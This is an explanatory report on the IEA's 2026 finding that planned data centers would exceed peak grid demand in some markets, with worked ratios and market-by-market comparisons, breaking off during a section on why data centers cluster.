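# Planned data centers and peak electricity demand: the IEA's 2026 finding

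## The IEA's finding and the terms needed to read it

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies have used data centers for decades to store files, host websites and process payments. Much of the new construction is for artificial intelligence (AI), and the largest sites that train and run AI models can each use as much electricity as a city. They usually get it from the public grid, the network of power stations, lines and substations that also supplies homes, shops and factories.

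On 19 November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization that advises its member countries on energy, published the 2026 edition of its *World Energy Outlook*. In it, the IEA reports that in some of the most important growth markets, planned data centers would need more power than the grid's current peak demand if developers built every project.

The finding describes what developers have proposed, and the IEA does not predict that all of it will be built. Developers later abandon some of the sites they announce, and they request more power than they end up using.

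News outlets reported the finding the same week in slightly different words. The Chinese financial portal East Money (东方财富网) reported in *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) that the planned projects, if all of them go ahead, would exceed current peak demand in some of the technology's main growth markets. A second Chinese article, 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), includes the same condition and specifies that the peak is local. O'Sullivan's *Data centers and AI* (2026) omits the condition and refers to data centers "already announced" and the peak of the entire local electricity system.

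These are paraphrases, two of them in Chinese, so no single word should be given much weight. The differences between them may still matter, because "local" could mean a country, a state or one utility's territory, and an announced project is less firm than one with a signed contract. None of the three articles names a market, gives a ratio or gives the number of markets the IEA is describing. Identifying the places that fit the description requires figures from individual grids.

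### The agency, the Outlook and its scenarios

Governments of oil-importing countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the 1973 oil shock. Its remit has since grown to include gas, coal, renewables, electricity markets and energy efficiency. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* lists 32 member countries and 13 association countries, a looser group that includes China, India and Indonesia. The agency collects statistics, publishes projections and argues for policies. It does not run grids or approve connections, so its comparison does not directly affect whether a given data center gets power.

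The *World Energy Outlook* is the IEA's main annual publication. In *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) calls it one of the most influential yearly contributions to understanding where the global energy system is heading. The 2026 edition came out in the last days of the COP31 climate talks in Antalya, Turkey. Much of it deals with the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which has disrupted oil and gas supplies, and with the shift to electricity that the crisis has sped up. The report also covers data centers.

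The Outlook uses scenarios, each based on an assumption about what governments will do. As Evans explains, the Current Policies Scenario counts only measures that governments have already legislated for or brought into force. The Stated Policies Scenario also includes policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into effect. It counts a pledge only if firm policy backs it. A third scenario starts from the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 and works backwards to what the world would have to do to reach it.

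Most of the data center figures in this section come from the Stated Policies Scenario, which the Outlook covers in its own chapter, IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026). They show where present policy would lead if it held. The comparison with peak demand sets developers' current plans against the current peak on grids, so it needs no assumption about what governments will do by 2030.

### Power, energy and the peak

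Electricity statistics use both power and energy, which are easy to confuse. Power is the rate at which something draws electricity at a given moment, and energy is the total amount it draws over a period. A heater that draws 2 kilowatts uses 6 kilowatt-hours in three hours. Statistics for whole grids use gigawatts (GW), each equal to a million kilowatts, and terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a billion kilowatt-hours. A data center that drew 1 GW constantly for a year (8,760 hours) would use 8.76 TWh.

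The IEA's finding is about power, in gigawatts, while the agency's best-known projection for data centers, about 1,000 TWh in 2030, is about energy. Spread evenly over a year, 1,000 TWh is an average draw of about 114 GW for all the world's data centers. Calculating a site's yearly consumption from its size also requires its load factor, which is the average power it draws over a period divided by the maximum. A 1 GW site with a load factor of 60% uses about 5.3 TWh a year, compared with 8.76 TWh if it ran at full power all year.

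Peak demand is the highest power that a grid's customers draw at one moment in a stated period, usually a year. Depending on the climate, it tends to come on a hot afternoon or a cold evening, when air conditioners or heaters raise demand well above its average. Grids store little electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment, and planners size power stations and lines to meet the peak. Peak demand therefore gives a fair idea of a grid's size, though operators also keep some generation in reserve above it.

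The other side of the comparison is the pipeline, which here means all data center projects in an area that are announced, requested, contracted or under construction but not yet operating. It includes both half-finished campuses with signed supply contracts and sites that exist only in a press release.

Each project is counted at its requested capacity, the maximum power the developer asks the grid to be able to supply. The request normally covers the whole finished site. A developer who plans five buildings over eight years may request enough power for all five at the start, since asking for more later could mean waiting again.

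To get that power, the developer applies to the company that owns the local lines or to the system operator, which balances supply and demand on the grid and usually studies connection requests. Projects that have applied but are not yet connected form the connection queue. The queue overlaps with the data center pipeline, but it also includes other projects, such as steel plants, and excludes announced data centers whose developers have not applied.

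The pipeline-to-peak ratio is the pipeline's total requested capacity divided by the grid's current peak demand. The IEA's finding means that this ratio is above one in some important markets. For example, if a grid has a peak of 10 GW and developers have asked for twelve sites of 1 GW each, the ratio is 1.2.

The twelve sites' demand would add to existing customers' demand. If all twelve drew their full capacity at the busiest hour, the grid would have to deliver 22 GW, which is more than twice the old peak rather than 20% above it. This is an upper limit, since sites rarely draw all the capacity they have requested, but it explains why a ratio near or above one alarms grid planners.

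### The projections for 2030

The IEA's global numbers are less dramatic than a doubling of a regional grid. It expects data centers to use about 1,000 TWh a year by the end of the decade, which is double the current level according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the figure to the Stated Policies Scenario.

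O'Sullivan adds that 1,000 TWh is about 3% of global electricity demand. The article is a weak source, published on a general news site in what looks like machine translation, but other IEA figures support the percentage. According to DevelopmentAid's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*, the agency put world consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025 and forecast 30,700 TWh for 2027, with growth of 3.8% in 2027. If growth continued at that rate until 2030, the world would use about 34,300 TWh that year, and 1,000 TWh would be 2.9% of it. If growth stopped after 2027, the share would be 3.3%.

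World electricity consumption is rising by about 1,050 TWh a year between 2025 and 2027. If data centers add 500 TWh over five years, they account for about 100 TWh a year, or roughly a tenth of that growth. *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, the IEA's announcement of those forecasts, lists data centers among the causes, along with industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning.

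Measured by investment, data centers look large even at world scale. According to 东方财富网, investors put $565 billion into them in 2025 and will put in about $4 trillion by 2030, with about three quarters of the additional money going to sites dedicated to AI. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) gives the same $4 trillion total. If that total covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, the average is $800 billion a year, about 40% above the 2025 level.

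O'Sullivan reports that the IEA expects developers to complete 120 GW of new capacity worldwide by the end of the decade, more than three quarters of it for servers designed for AI. The source for this number is also weak, but the number is consistent with the energy projection. An extra 500 TWh a year is an average draw of 57 GW, a little under half of 120 GW, which is plausible for a fleet in which many sites have only just opened and are still filling up with computers. If the figure is right, the pipelines of individual markets can be compared with it.

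The IEA expects the projected growth to raise carbon dioxide emissions from data centers by 70% by 2030. According to Kitson, natural gas will then supply around 60% of data center electricity in the United States, coal will supply nearly half of the energy for AI data centers in China, and renewables will cover around 70% of data centers' needs in the European Union.

### How 3% of the world can exceed the peak of one grid

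Data centers can overwhelm a grid even though they will use only about 3% of the world's electricity. The main reason is that the 3% is a global average, and data centers are concentrated in a few areas, while large areas have almost none.

Data centers drawing 5 GW at full power all year would use about 44 TWh, a little over 0.1% of the world's electricity consumption in 2030 and too little to show on a global chart. If they were all on one grid with a peak of 10 GW, they would equal half of that peak. In the IEA's larger example, fewer than a hundred large AI sites totaling 50 GW would need about as much power as Great Britain does at its peak. Running at full power all year, those sites would use about 438 TWh, or about 1.3% of world consumption in 2030.

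A global percentage also leaves out the limits on moving electricity. Spare capacity in one country can serve a data center in another only if power lines with room for the extra load connect the two. Even within a country, a data center needs a nearby substation that can carry its load.

The two numbers also count different things. The 3% covers data centers that the IEA expects to be running in 2030, while a pipeline covers every project developers have proposed, including sites that would open after 2030 and sites that will never open. A market's pipeline could therefore be larger than its current peak demand, and its data centers could still use only a modest share of its electricity in 2030.

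### What the IEA had reported before

The November 2026 finding is the latest in work the agency has been publishing since April 2025, when it released a special report, *Energy and AI*. The report's chapter on demand, IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, estimated that data centers consumed about 415 TWh in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 TWh for 2030. The agency already estimated then that grid constraints, if not addressed, could delay around a fifth of planned data center projects.

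The previous *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2025, estimated that data center investment would reach $580 billion that year, according to Down To Earth's *World Energy Outlook 2025*. The IEA now puts the 2025 figure at $565 billion, slightly less than it had expected.

The IEA's second special report on AI, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, followed in April 2026 and allowed a first check on the projections. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centers' electricity demand grew by 17% in 2025, as the agency had projected, and consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. Growth of 17% from 415 TWh in 2024 gives about 485 TWh for 2025, which is consistent with calling 1,000 TWh a doubling. Consumption would have to grow by 15 to 16% a year to reach 1,000 TWh in five years, slightly more slowly than it did in 2025, so the projection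 does not depend on growth accelerating further.

The IEA's finding could still be wrong in either direction. The agency describes AI's energy demand as the product of three uncertain trends: improving efficiency, rapidly rising use, and new abilities that can use far more energy per task. It also says that nobody has comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI, and asks technology companies to disclose more about their consumption.

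The April 2026 report also covered trouble with grid connections. The full title of its announcement, IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, refers to "tightening bottlenecks driving a scramble for solutions". The solutions it discusses include gas plants at the data center, which can have trouble following the rapid swings in an AI site's demand, and batteries to smooth those swings.

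The global total and the strain on grids were both already known by November 2026. The 2030 projection had moved from about 945 to about 1,000 TWh in nineteen months, a 6% change that may be partly rounding. Evans observes that the Outlook's main scenarios changed little from the previous year despite the Hormuz crisis, so the warning cannot come from a steeper forecast. The new Outlook adds a way to measure the strain. It compares the power that developers want in a market with the most that the market's customers now draw at once. The same comparison can be made for any grid operator that publishes its requests and its peak.

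## How planned capacity is compared with peak demand

Calculating the pipeline-to-peak ratio takes one division. If C₁ to Cₙ are the capacities that developers have requested for the *n* projects in an area, and P is the current peak demand there, the plain ratio R is:

R = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / P

A hypothetical grid with a peak demand of 40 GW and 50 GW of planned data centers has a ratio of planned capacity to peak demand of 50 / 40, or 1.25, so it would fit the IEA's description. To calculate the ratio for a real grid, an analyst has to decide which projects to include, what counts as a project's capacity and which peak to divide by. Different choices can give the same grid a ratio well above one or well below it.

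### Which projects to count

Most projects become more likely to be built in stages. A developer first announces a location and a size, sometimes before it owns the land. It then applies for a grid connection. If the developer and the grid company agree on terms after a study, they sign a contract, and the developer usually has to put down money. Construction tends to come last, though some developers clear land before they have a contract and others announce nothing until construction is well under way.

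Suppose that the 50 GW in the example splits into 5 GW under construction, 10 GW with a contract only, 20 GW with an application only and 15 GW that developers have merely announced. The ratio then depends on where the analyst stops counting:

| Projects counted | Total capacity | Ratio to a 40 GW peak |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 5 GW | 0.13 |
| Also those with a contract | 15 GW | 0.38 |
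| Also those with an application | 35 GW | 0.88 |
| Also those only announced | 50 GW | 1.25 |

Planned data center capacity on this grid exceeds peak demand only if the count includes sites for which nobody has yet applied for power. Press accounts of the IEA's finding refer to "planned" or "announced" projects, which suggests a broad count.

The ratio also depends on whether the queue includes customers other than data centers. According to the IEA (2026), data centers made up around three-quarters of the queue of large loads at ERCOT, the Texas system operator, in December 2024. Dividing the whole queue by peak demand would therefore have given a ratio about a third higher than counting data centers alone.

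For its worldwide count of projects, the IEA uses a narrower list of commercial data centers, meaning those of the largest cloud companies and those that rent out space. It excludes server halls that banks or governments run for themselves. At the start of 2026, the projects on this list were enough to at least double the world's installed capacity. For the European Union, the agency puts the capacity implied by the pipeline at 2.3 times installed capacity.

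These figures compare planned data centers with existing ones, not with peak demand. If a region has few data centers, its pipeline can be many times its installed data center capacity and still be small relative to its grid. In the Middle East, for instance, the planned gigawatt-scale sites total about ten times the region's installed data center capacity, but the whole pipeline is just under 10 GW.

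Counting only sites under construction still leaves some doubt. Morales reports a projected capacity of around 50 GW for the 93 large AI factories that the IEA follows by satellite. That averages about 540 MW per site when finished. A satellite image can show that work has started on the first building of a campus, but the developer may not open the last one for years, if at all.

### Requested, installed and drawn

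One site can have several capacity figures. Suppose a developer requests 1,000 MW from the grid for a campus designed to draw at most 900 MW, keeping the rest as a margin. Part of the 900 MW runs cooling and other support equipment, to which the IEA's 2025 special report attributed about 20% of the projected growth in data center electricity use. If the same share applies to the campus, 720 MW is left for computing equipment, and this is its IT capacity.

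A press release might give any of these three numbers, but the campus draws less power than any of them. If the operator has filled half the halls two years after opening, the campus has 360 MW of computing equipment and needs 90 MW for cooling and support. When everything runs at three-quarters of its rating, the campus draws about 340 MW, a third of the original request.

IT capacity understates the power the grid would have to supply. Engineers convert it to total demand using power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If cooling and support take a fifth of a site's power, its PUE is 1.25. At that PUE, if the 50 GW in the example were IT capacity, the finished sites would need 62.5 GW, and the plain ratio would be 1.56 instead of 1.25. A list compiled from press releases may mix the two kinds of capacity, in which case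 no single conversion can correct it.

According to the IEA, data centers often oversize their grid connections at first. One likely reason is that the equipment changes faster than the grid. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the agency expects another fourfold increase by 2027, when a rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households. Developers applying today don't know how much power servers will draw in 2030, so requesting too much capacity is safer than requesting too little, at least where the request itself costs little.

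### Which peak to divide by

A record peak may come from one exceptional heat wave or cold snap. If the hypothetical grid set a record of 42 GW some years ago but peaked at only 38 GW in a recent mild year, its ratio of planned capacity to peak demand is 1.19 using the record and 1.32 using the recent peak. Rooftop solar panels also complicate the comparison, because they lower the demand that the grid's meters record without lowering the electricity households use.

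The IEA describes 50 GW as equivalent to Great Britain's entire peak demand, while the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* puts the UK's current peak at 45 GW. Developers have proposed 50 GW of data centres there, so the ratio of planned capacity to peak demand is 1.0 with the first figure and 1.1 with the second. Rounding probably explains much of the gap, and a ratio this close to one is weak evidence that planned capacity is either above or below peak demand.

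Using the current peak also compares today's demand with sites that will open over many years. If other demand on the hypothetical grid grew by 2% a year, the 40 GW peak would rise to about 47 GW after eight years, and the same pipeline would be 1.07 times that peak. However, using the current peak avoids the need to forecast demand.

The choice of area can affect the ratio more than the choice of year. Suppose one utility's zone within the invented grid has a peak of 5 GW and has attracted 10 GW of the planned projects. The zone's ratio is 2.0, while the grid's is still 1.25. Both are correct, but the grid's ratio is more useful for questions about generation, because power stations anywhere on a grid can help to supply a new site if the lines between them have room. The zone's ratio is better for judging whether local lines and substations can cope.

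The peaks of separate zones can add up to more than the peak of the whole grid, because the zones may peak at different times. A mountain zone, for example, may peak on a January evening and a city on an August afternoon. Using that higher sum as peak demand would make the ratio of planned capacity to peak demand too low.

### Adjusting for what developers build and sites draw

The plain ratio would only be a good guide to future demand if developers finished every project and every site drew its full request at the grid's busiest moment. A more realistic version multiplies each project's requested capacity by two more numbers. One is *b*, the chance that the developer builds it. The other is *s*, the share of its request that the finished site would draw at the moment of system peak. The adjusted ratio A is:

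A = (b₁s₁C₁ + b₂s₂C₂ + … + bₙsₙCₙ) / P

In the invented case, suppose developers build 40% of the 50 GW, and the finished sites draw 60% of the power they requested at the peak. They add 50 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12 GW, which is 30% of the 40 GW peak. The adjusted ratio is therefore 0.30, compared with a plain ratio of 1.25 for the same pipeline.

Both percentages are guesses, so the table below uses a range of values for each. Each cell gives the demand that the new sites add at the peak and its share of the old peak.

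| Share of capacity built | Sites draw 40% at the peak | Sites draw 60% | Sites draw 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 GW (10%) | 6 GW (15%) | 8 GW (20%) |
| 40% | 8 GW (20%) | 12 GW (30%) | 16 GW (40%) |
| 60% | 12 GW (30%) | 18 GW (45%) | 24 GW (60%) |
| 80% | 16 GW (40%) | 24 GW (60%) | 32 GW (80%) |

The results differ by a factor of eight. The new sites would add as much as the whole existing peak only if the two shares multiplied together reached 80%, for example if 90% of the capacity were built and the sites drew 89% of that capacity. That looks very unlikely. But even the smallest result, 4 GW, is roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors, and the grid would have to supply it on top of what it supplies now.

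The table applies one completion rate to all the capacity, which can mislead when large and small projects have different chances of completion. Suppose the 50 GW consists of six 5 GW sites, each with a 20% chance of completion, and forty 0.5 GW sites, each with a 70% chance. On average, developers would build 20 GW, or 40% of the capacity, but complete 63% of the projects. Applying the 63% to the full 50 GW would give nearly 32 GW. It therefore needs to be clear whether a completion rate is a share of projects or of gigawatts.

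An average can also be a poor guide when a few sites dominate. The six large sites contribute 6 GW to the average, but each is 5 GW, so together they cannot add exactly 6 GW. If the sites' outcomes are independent, the chance that developers build none of them is about one in four, and the chance that they build at least two, or 10 GW, is about one in three. The IEA similarly says that the cancellation or delay of just one of the gigawatt-scale projects announced in 2025 could fundamentally change the outlook for some regions. Many of these projects exceed their host country's entire installed capacity.

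Many projects depend on the same capital markets and chip supply, so their outcomes are linked. The IEA expects the pace of growth to be sensitive to investors' views of the returns on AI. Projects may therefore go ahead or fail together, which makes the outcomes at both ends of the table more likely than they would be if the projects were independent.

### Load factors and ramp-up

The share of its capacity that a data center draws at peak demand is hard to estimate because good measurements are scarce. The IEA observes in the notes to its chart of installed capacity, *Data centre capacity as a share of peak demand by selected country*, that operators typically publish figures such as PUE and emissions but not detailed data on actual electricity use. Company-wide totals are also incomplete. The IEA estimates that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta used 110 TWh in 2024, an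 average of about 12.5 GW, but it had to derive Amazon's part from figures on water.

Data centers worldwide have a load factor of roughly half. The IEA puts their consumption at 485 TWh in 2025, an average draw of 55 GW. The property firm JLL puts global capacity at 103 GW, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*. Dividing average draw by capacity gives a load factor of about 54%. If JLL's figure covers only computing equipment, the capacity of the whole sites is nearer 129 GW and the load factor about 43%. The IEA and JLL may not count the same buildings, so the data don't support a more exact estimate than "around half".

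The adjusted ratio requires data centers' power draw at the moment of peak demand, not their yearly average. They may draw more than their average on a grid that peaks on hot afternoons, when cooling equipment works hardest, and less on one that peaks on winter evenings. The IEA expects their contribution to the peak to be "materially lower" than installed capacity, because sites differ in how hard they run, are spread over different places and may reach their own maximum at another time. It therefore treats capacity divided by peak demand as an upper bound. This caution applies even more to planned capacity, much of which does not exist yet.

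New sites also take time to fill with servers. The IEA gives this gradual installation as one reason why the peak load of data centers is often uncertain, but it does not provide a typical schedule. In the worked case, suppose that developers open the 20 GW evenly over five years and operators take three years to fill each site. At the end of the fifth year, the sites would hold 14 GW of working capacity. At a 60% draw, they would add 8.4 GW, or 21%, to the peak. They would reach the full 12 GW at the end of the eighth year.

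The supply of chips limits how quickly planned data centers can come into use. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, can support at most about 25 GW of AI-ready servers a year worldwide through 2027. The hypothetical grid has 50 GW of planned data centers, which would hold 40 GW of servers if a fifth of the capacity went to cooling and support. If all of those servers were for AI, they would need more than a year and a half of the world's production of this memory.

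Training AI models and using them place different demands on a grid. During training, thousands of chips work in sync on one model, often for weeks, regardless of the time of day. Power draw can therefore stay high overnight and fall when a run ends or fails. When models are in use, power draw depends on when people and programs send requests, so it is more likely to be high in working hours and may coincide with the grid's peak demand. Companies can move some of this work between regions. Without better data from operators, it is unclear how much training and use differ in average power draw.

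Both kinds of work can cause rapid swings in power demand. The IEA reports that server load in AI data centers repeatedly changes by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. A site alternating evenly between full power and half power would average 75% of full power over an hour, but without batteries to smooth the swings, its connection would have to carry 100%. Sites therefore have a physical reason to request more capacity than they draw on average, in addition to caution about future growth.

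### Checking the global figures

We can test these ideas against the IEA's global projection of an extra 500 TWh a year by 2030, or 57 GW on average. That is 48% of what the 120 GW of new capacity that O'Sullivan reports could use at full power. If the 120 GW covers only computing equipment, the sites would need about 150 GW with cooling and support, and the share falls to 38%. The 120 GW figure still needs checking against other numbers.

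Slow filling could explain a load as low as 48%. If developers opened the 120 GW evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, and each site took two years to fill, working capacity would average 84 GW during 2030. The extra 57 GW would be 68% of that capacity. If each site took three years to fill, working capacity would average 72 GW and the load would be 79%. The projections are therefore consistent with new sites that run at a fairly high load once they are full, although the filling times are assumptions.

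Projected server additions give a similar total. In the IEA's central projection from April 2026, annual additions of AI servers reach around 20 GW by 2030, not counting power for cooling, and shipments of AI chips rise 2.2-fold from 2025. If the power of the added servers grows in proportion to chip shipments, additions would start from about 9 GW in 2025 and total nearly 80 GW over the following five years. If 20 GW were added in each of those five years, the total would be 100 GW. O'Sullivan reports that over three-quarters of the 120 GW is for AI-optimized servers. That would be more than 90 GW, which is plausible on this evidence.

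JLL's forecast is somewhat lower. EconoTimes reports that JLL expects global capacity to grow by 97 GW, reaching 200 GW by 2030. The extra 57 GW would then be 59% of the added capacity. JLL and the IEA may define capacity differently, and some new servers will replace old ones without adding to the total. The 120 GW figure is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but it is not precise enough to show how much of its capacity any one site will use.

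### Why peak demand is not a supply limit

Planners normally keep more supply on a grid than peak demand requires because power stations break down, forecasts can be wrong and the weather can be worse than expected. The reserve margin is the amount of dependable supply above peak demand, expressed as a percentage of that peak. To have a 15% margin, a grid with a 40 GW peak needs 46 GW of dependable supply.

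New data centers raise peak demand, and the reserve grows with it. If the sites in the worked case add 12 GW, the combined peak is 52 GW and the supply needed is 59.8 GW, which is 13.8 GW more than before. If developers built all 50 GW and every site drew its full request at the peak, the combined peak would be 90 GW and the supply needed would be 103.5 GW.

The combined peak may also come at a different time from the old one. Suppose existing customers draw 40 GW on an August afternoon and 39 GW on a January evening, and data centers draw 12 GW in August but 14 GW in January because people use AI services more then. Total demand is 52 GW in August and 53 GW in January, so the peak moves to January. Planners therefore have to add the two kinds of demand for every hour, not just the hour of the old peak.

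Generating capacity also has to be dependable when demand peaks. A solar farm may produce nothing on a winter evening, so a gigawatt of new panels does not cover a gigawatt of new data centers at that hour. According to the IEA, the Texas queue for new generation includes 225 GW of wind and solar but only 57 GW of natural gas, with batteries the largest single technology. The total for the generation queue therefore cannot be compared directly with the total for the queue of large loads.

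A shared grid can keep a relatively small reserve because many power stations are unlikely to fail at once. A site that depends on its own gas generators lacks that protection. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, so a 1 GW data center would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. On the invented grid, with its 15% margin, the same demand would require 1.15 GW of dependable supply.

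How much new demand a grid can take on therefore depends on its spare supply, which the pipeline-to-peak ratio leaves out. Suppose two grids each have a 40 GW peak and a 50 GW pipeline, giving both a ratio of 1.25. One has 42 GW of dependable supply, which is already less than it needs for a 15% margin, so it would have to build new power stations before it could safely connect any of the sites. The other has 60 GW, some of it built for factories that have since closed, and could supply the expected 12 GW while keeping that margin.

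## The markets where planned data centers exceed or approach peak demand

Great Britain narrowly fits the IEA's description. Press accounts of the finding name no markets, so the British figures do not show that the IEA was referring to Britain. Britain's pipeline and the 93 AI factories worldwide that Morales mentions each total about 50 GW, but they are separate.

### Great Britain

The IET, a British engineering institution, counts 140 proposed data center schemes that could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than current peak demand. The average scheme would need about 357 MW, compared with about 540 MW for the average AI factory in the IEA's worldwide count.

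The article discusses the IEA's April 2026 report, so it dates from that month or later. It gives no source for the British count and doesn't say how far along the schemes are. Their progress matters because the pipeline exceeds peak demand by so little. If developers dropped a tenth of the capacity, or 14 schemes of average size, the pipeline would only equal the peak.

The IET refers to the UK, but the British grid covers only England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland shares an electricity system with the Republic of Ireland, and its demand is too small to change the ratio much.

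The British pipeline looks far too large for developers to complete by 2030. According to O'Sullivan, the IEA expects 120 GW of new capacity worldwide by then, and the British pipeline equals 42% of that. If the sites drew half their requested capacity on average, they would use 219 TWh a year, or 44% of the global growth in data center consumption that the IEA projects. Britain is unlikely to attract such a large share, so many of the projects will probably open later, shrink or never open.

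Even if developers built only 15% of the planned capacity and, at the busiest hour, those sites drew 60% of the power they had requested, they would add 4.5 GW of demand, or a tenth of the current peak.

### Texas and Virginia

ERCOT runs the grid that serves about 90% of Texas's electricity demand. In December 2024, data centers made up three-quarters of its queue of large loads. If that share still holds, the whole queue has to exceed 1.33 times peak demand before the data centers alone exceed the peak.

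That share is now two years old. The threshold would be 1.11 times the peak if data centers now make up 90% of the queue, and 1.67 times if they make up 60%. Updating the ratio for Texas therefore requires a new breakdown of the queue as well as a new total.

Totals that include power stations are even less useful. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) puts the projects waiting in the world's connection queues at more than 2,500 GW, over three-quarters of the world's average power draw in 2025. This total combines large loads with storage and with wind and solar farms waiting to supply electricity.

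In Virginia, the ratio of planned data center capacity to peak demand depends on the area used. The utility Dominion supplies much of the state, and its grid is one zone of the system operated by PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM's peak demand is several times that of Dominion's zone, so the same projects give a much lower ratio when compared with PJM's peak.

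Even within the zone, the figures for planned data centers and peak demand may cover different customers. Local electricity cooperatives supply some of Virginia's data centers over Dominion's transmission lines. The zone's peak includes the cooperatives' customers, but a list of Dominion's own contracts can leave out the data centers the cooperatives plan to supply, which would make the ratio of planned data centers to peak demand too low.

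### Ireland

The best-known figure for Ireland is a projection that data centers could account for about 35% of the country's electricity use by 2035. A parliamentary committee heard this figure in September 2026, according to the Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

A share that high can occur with a ratio well below one. If average demand in 2035 is 65% of the peak and data centers draw half their capacity on average, their total capacity would be about 45% of that year's peak, including the sites running today. However, the projection covers what data centers are likely to use, and developers may have requested much more.

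Under the same assumptions, if developers built all 50 GW of the British pipeline and other demand stayed as it is, the new sites would use about 46% of Britain's electricity, a larger share than Ireland expects its data centers to use in 2035. The new sites would reach 35% if developers built a little over 31 GW, or 63% of the pipeline.

The Irish Times also reports that new data centers designed for AI need more power than 100,000 homes. If a home uses 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year, 100,000 homes draw about 46 MW on average. A site drawing that much at half its capacity would need a connection of about 90 MW, a quarter of the size of the average British scheme. Some Irish sites may be much larger, because the 100,000-home figure is a minimum.

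### Large markets that stay below their peak

In the European Union as a whole, planned data center capacity is far below peak demand. The pipeline is 2.3 times installed capacity, so it would equal peak demand only if existing data centers had a capacity of 43% of that peak. Under the assumptions used for Ireland, data centers with that much capacity would already be using about a third of the EU's electricity.

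Data centers' real share is a few percent. If that share were 3%, installed capacity would be about 4% of peak demand and the pipeline about 9%. If it were 5%, the pipeline would be about 15%. Counting noncommercial data centers would raise these figures somewhat, but the pipeline would still not be close to peak demand.

The Middle East's pipeline of just under 10 GW is also well below the region's peak demand. It equals about 22% of Britain's 45 GW peak, and the Middle East uses several times as much electricity as Britain. But the region has many separate national grids, so a few gigawatt-scale sites could be a large share of the peak in a small Gulf state.

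### China and the United States as a whole

China uses roughly 10,000 TWh of electricity a year, an average draw of about 1,140 GW. The United States uses a little over 4,000 TWh, or more than 450 GW on average. Peak demand is higher in both countries. The 120 GW of new data center capacity expected worldwide by 2030 equals about a quarter of the average US draw and about a tenth of China's.

These percentages cover the capacity the IEA expects developers to complete, and developers' requests may be far larger. The United States would need a pipeline of more than 450 GW, nine times the British one, to exceed its national peak demand. In a single state or utility zone, far fewer projects can match the local peak.

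Electricity demand is growing faster in China than in the United States. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), consumption will grow by 5.5% in China in 2026, partly because of manufacturing and electric vehicle charging. In the United States it will grow by close to 2%, led by data centers, air conditioning and industry.

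China's electricity demand grows by around 550 TWh in one year, more than the 500 TWh that the IEA expects data centers to add worldwide by 2030. US demand grows by about 80 TWh. Data centers on the scale of the British pipeline would use 219 TWh a year, equal to about five months of growth in China but more than two and a half years of growth in the US. China's grid companies and power producers are already expanding fast enough that they could supply many data centers, provided the new lines and power stations are in the right places.

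### The ratios compared

The table gives two ratios for Great Britain because the IET and the IEA use different peaks. The EU's ratio is an estimate based on installed capacity, and the Middle East's is an upper limit. Texas, Virginia and Ireland are missing because the figures above do not include their pipelines in gigawatts.

| Market | Pipeline | Projects counted | Peak demand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
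| Great Britain, IET's peak | 50 GW (IET, April 2026 or later) | 140 proposed schemes, stage not stated | 45 GW (IET) | 1.1 |
| Great Britain, IEA's peak | 50 GW (IET, April 2026 or later) | 140 proposed schemes, stage not stated | About 50 GW (IEA, November 2026) | 1.0 |
| European Union | 2.3 times installed capacity (IEA, 2026) | Commercial data centers | Estimated from data centers' share of electricity use | About 0.1 |
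| Middle East | Just under 10 GW (IEA, 2026) | All planned data centers on the IEA's list | Well above 45 GW | Below 0.22 |

These ratios are not strictly comparable. The British count may include schemes at an earlier stage than those on the IEA's lists, and Britain has one grid while the EU and the Middle East have many. Weather also affects demand. An early monsoon held India's consumption growth to 1.6% in 2025, and the IEA expects 7% growth in 2026. Capacity overstates data centers' effect on the peak partly because, according to the IEA, some sites will generate their own power or draw less from the grid when supply is short.

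## Why data centers cluster and what that does to local grids

Data centers use only a small share of the world's electricity but, according to the IEA, as much as 20–30% in the states, regions and metropolitan areas where they cluster. Most of the reasons for building them close together are older than the AI boom, and some matter little to a site that trains AI models.

### Why companies build close together

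A data center needs fast links to many networks. Long-distance fiber-optic cables follow a limited number of routes, often beside railways and highways, and they meet at exchange points, buildings where network companies plug their equipment directly into each other's. An operator near an exchange point can reach dozens of networks through a few kilometers of cable. Each network that joins makes the exchange point more useful to the others. Northern Virginia had one of the first large exchange points in the early 1990s. Nearly all of the region's planned projects are still inside the existing cluster or right next to it, and the IEA cites the existing communications infrastructure as a reason.

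Distance also causes delay. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal needs at least 1 millisecond to travel 100 km and back. People loading a web page hardly notice a delay of 10 or 20 milliseconds, but some uses, such as online games and financial trading, are more sensitive to it.

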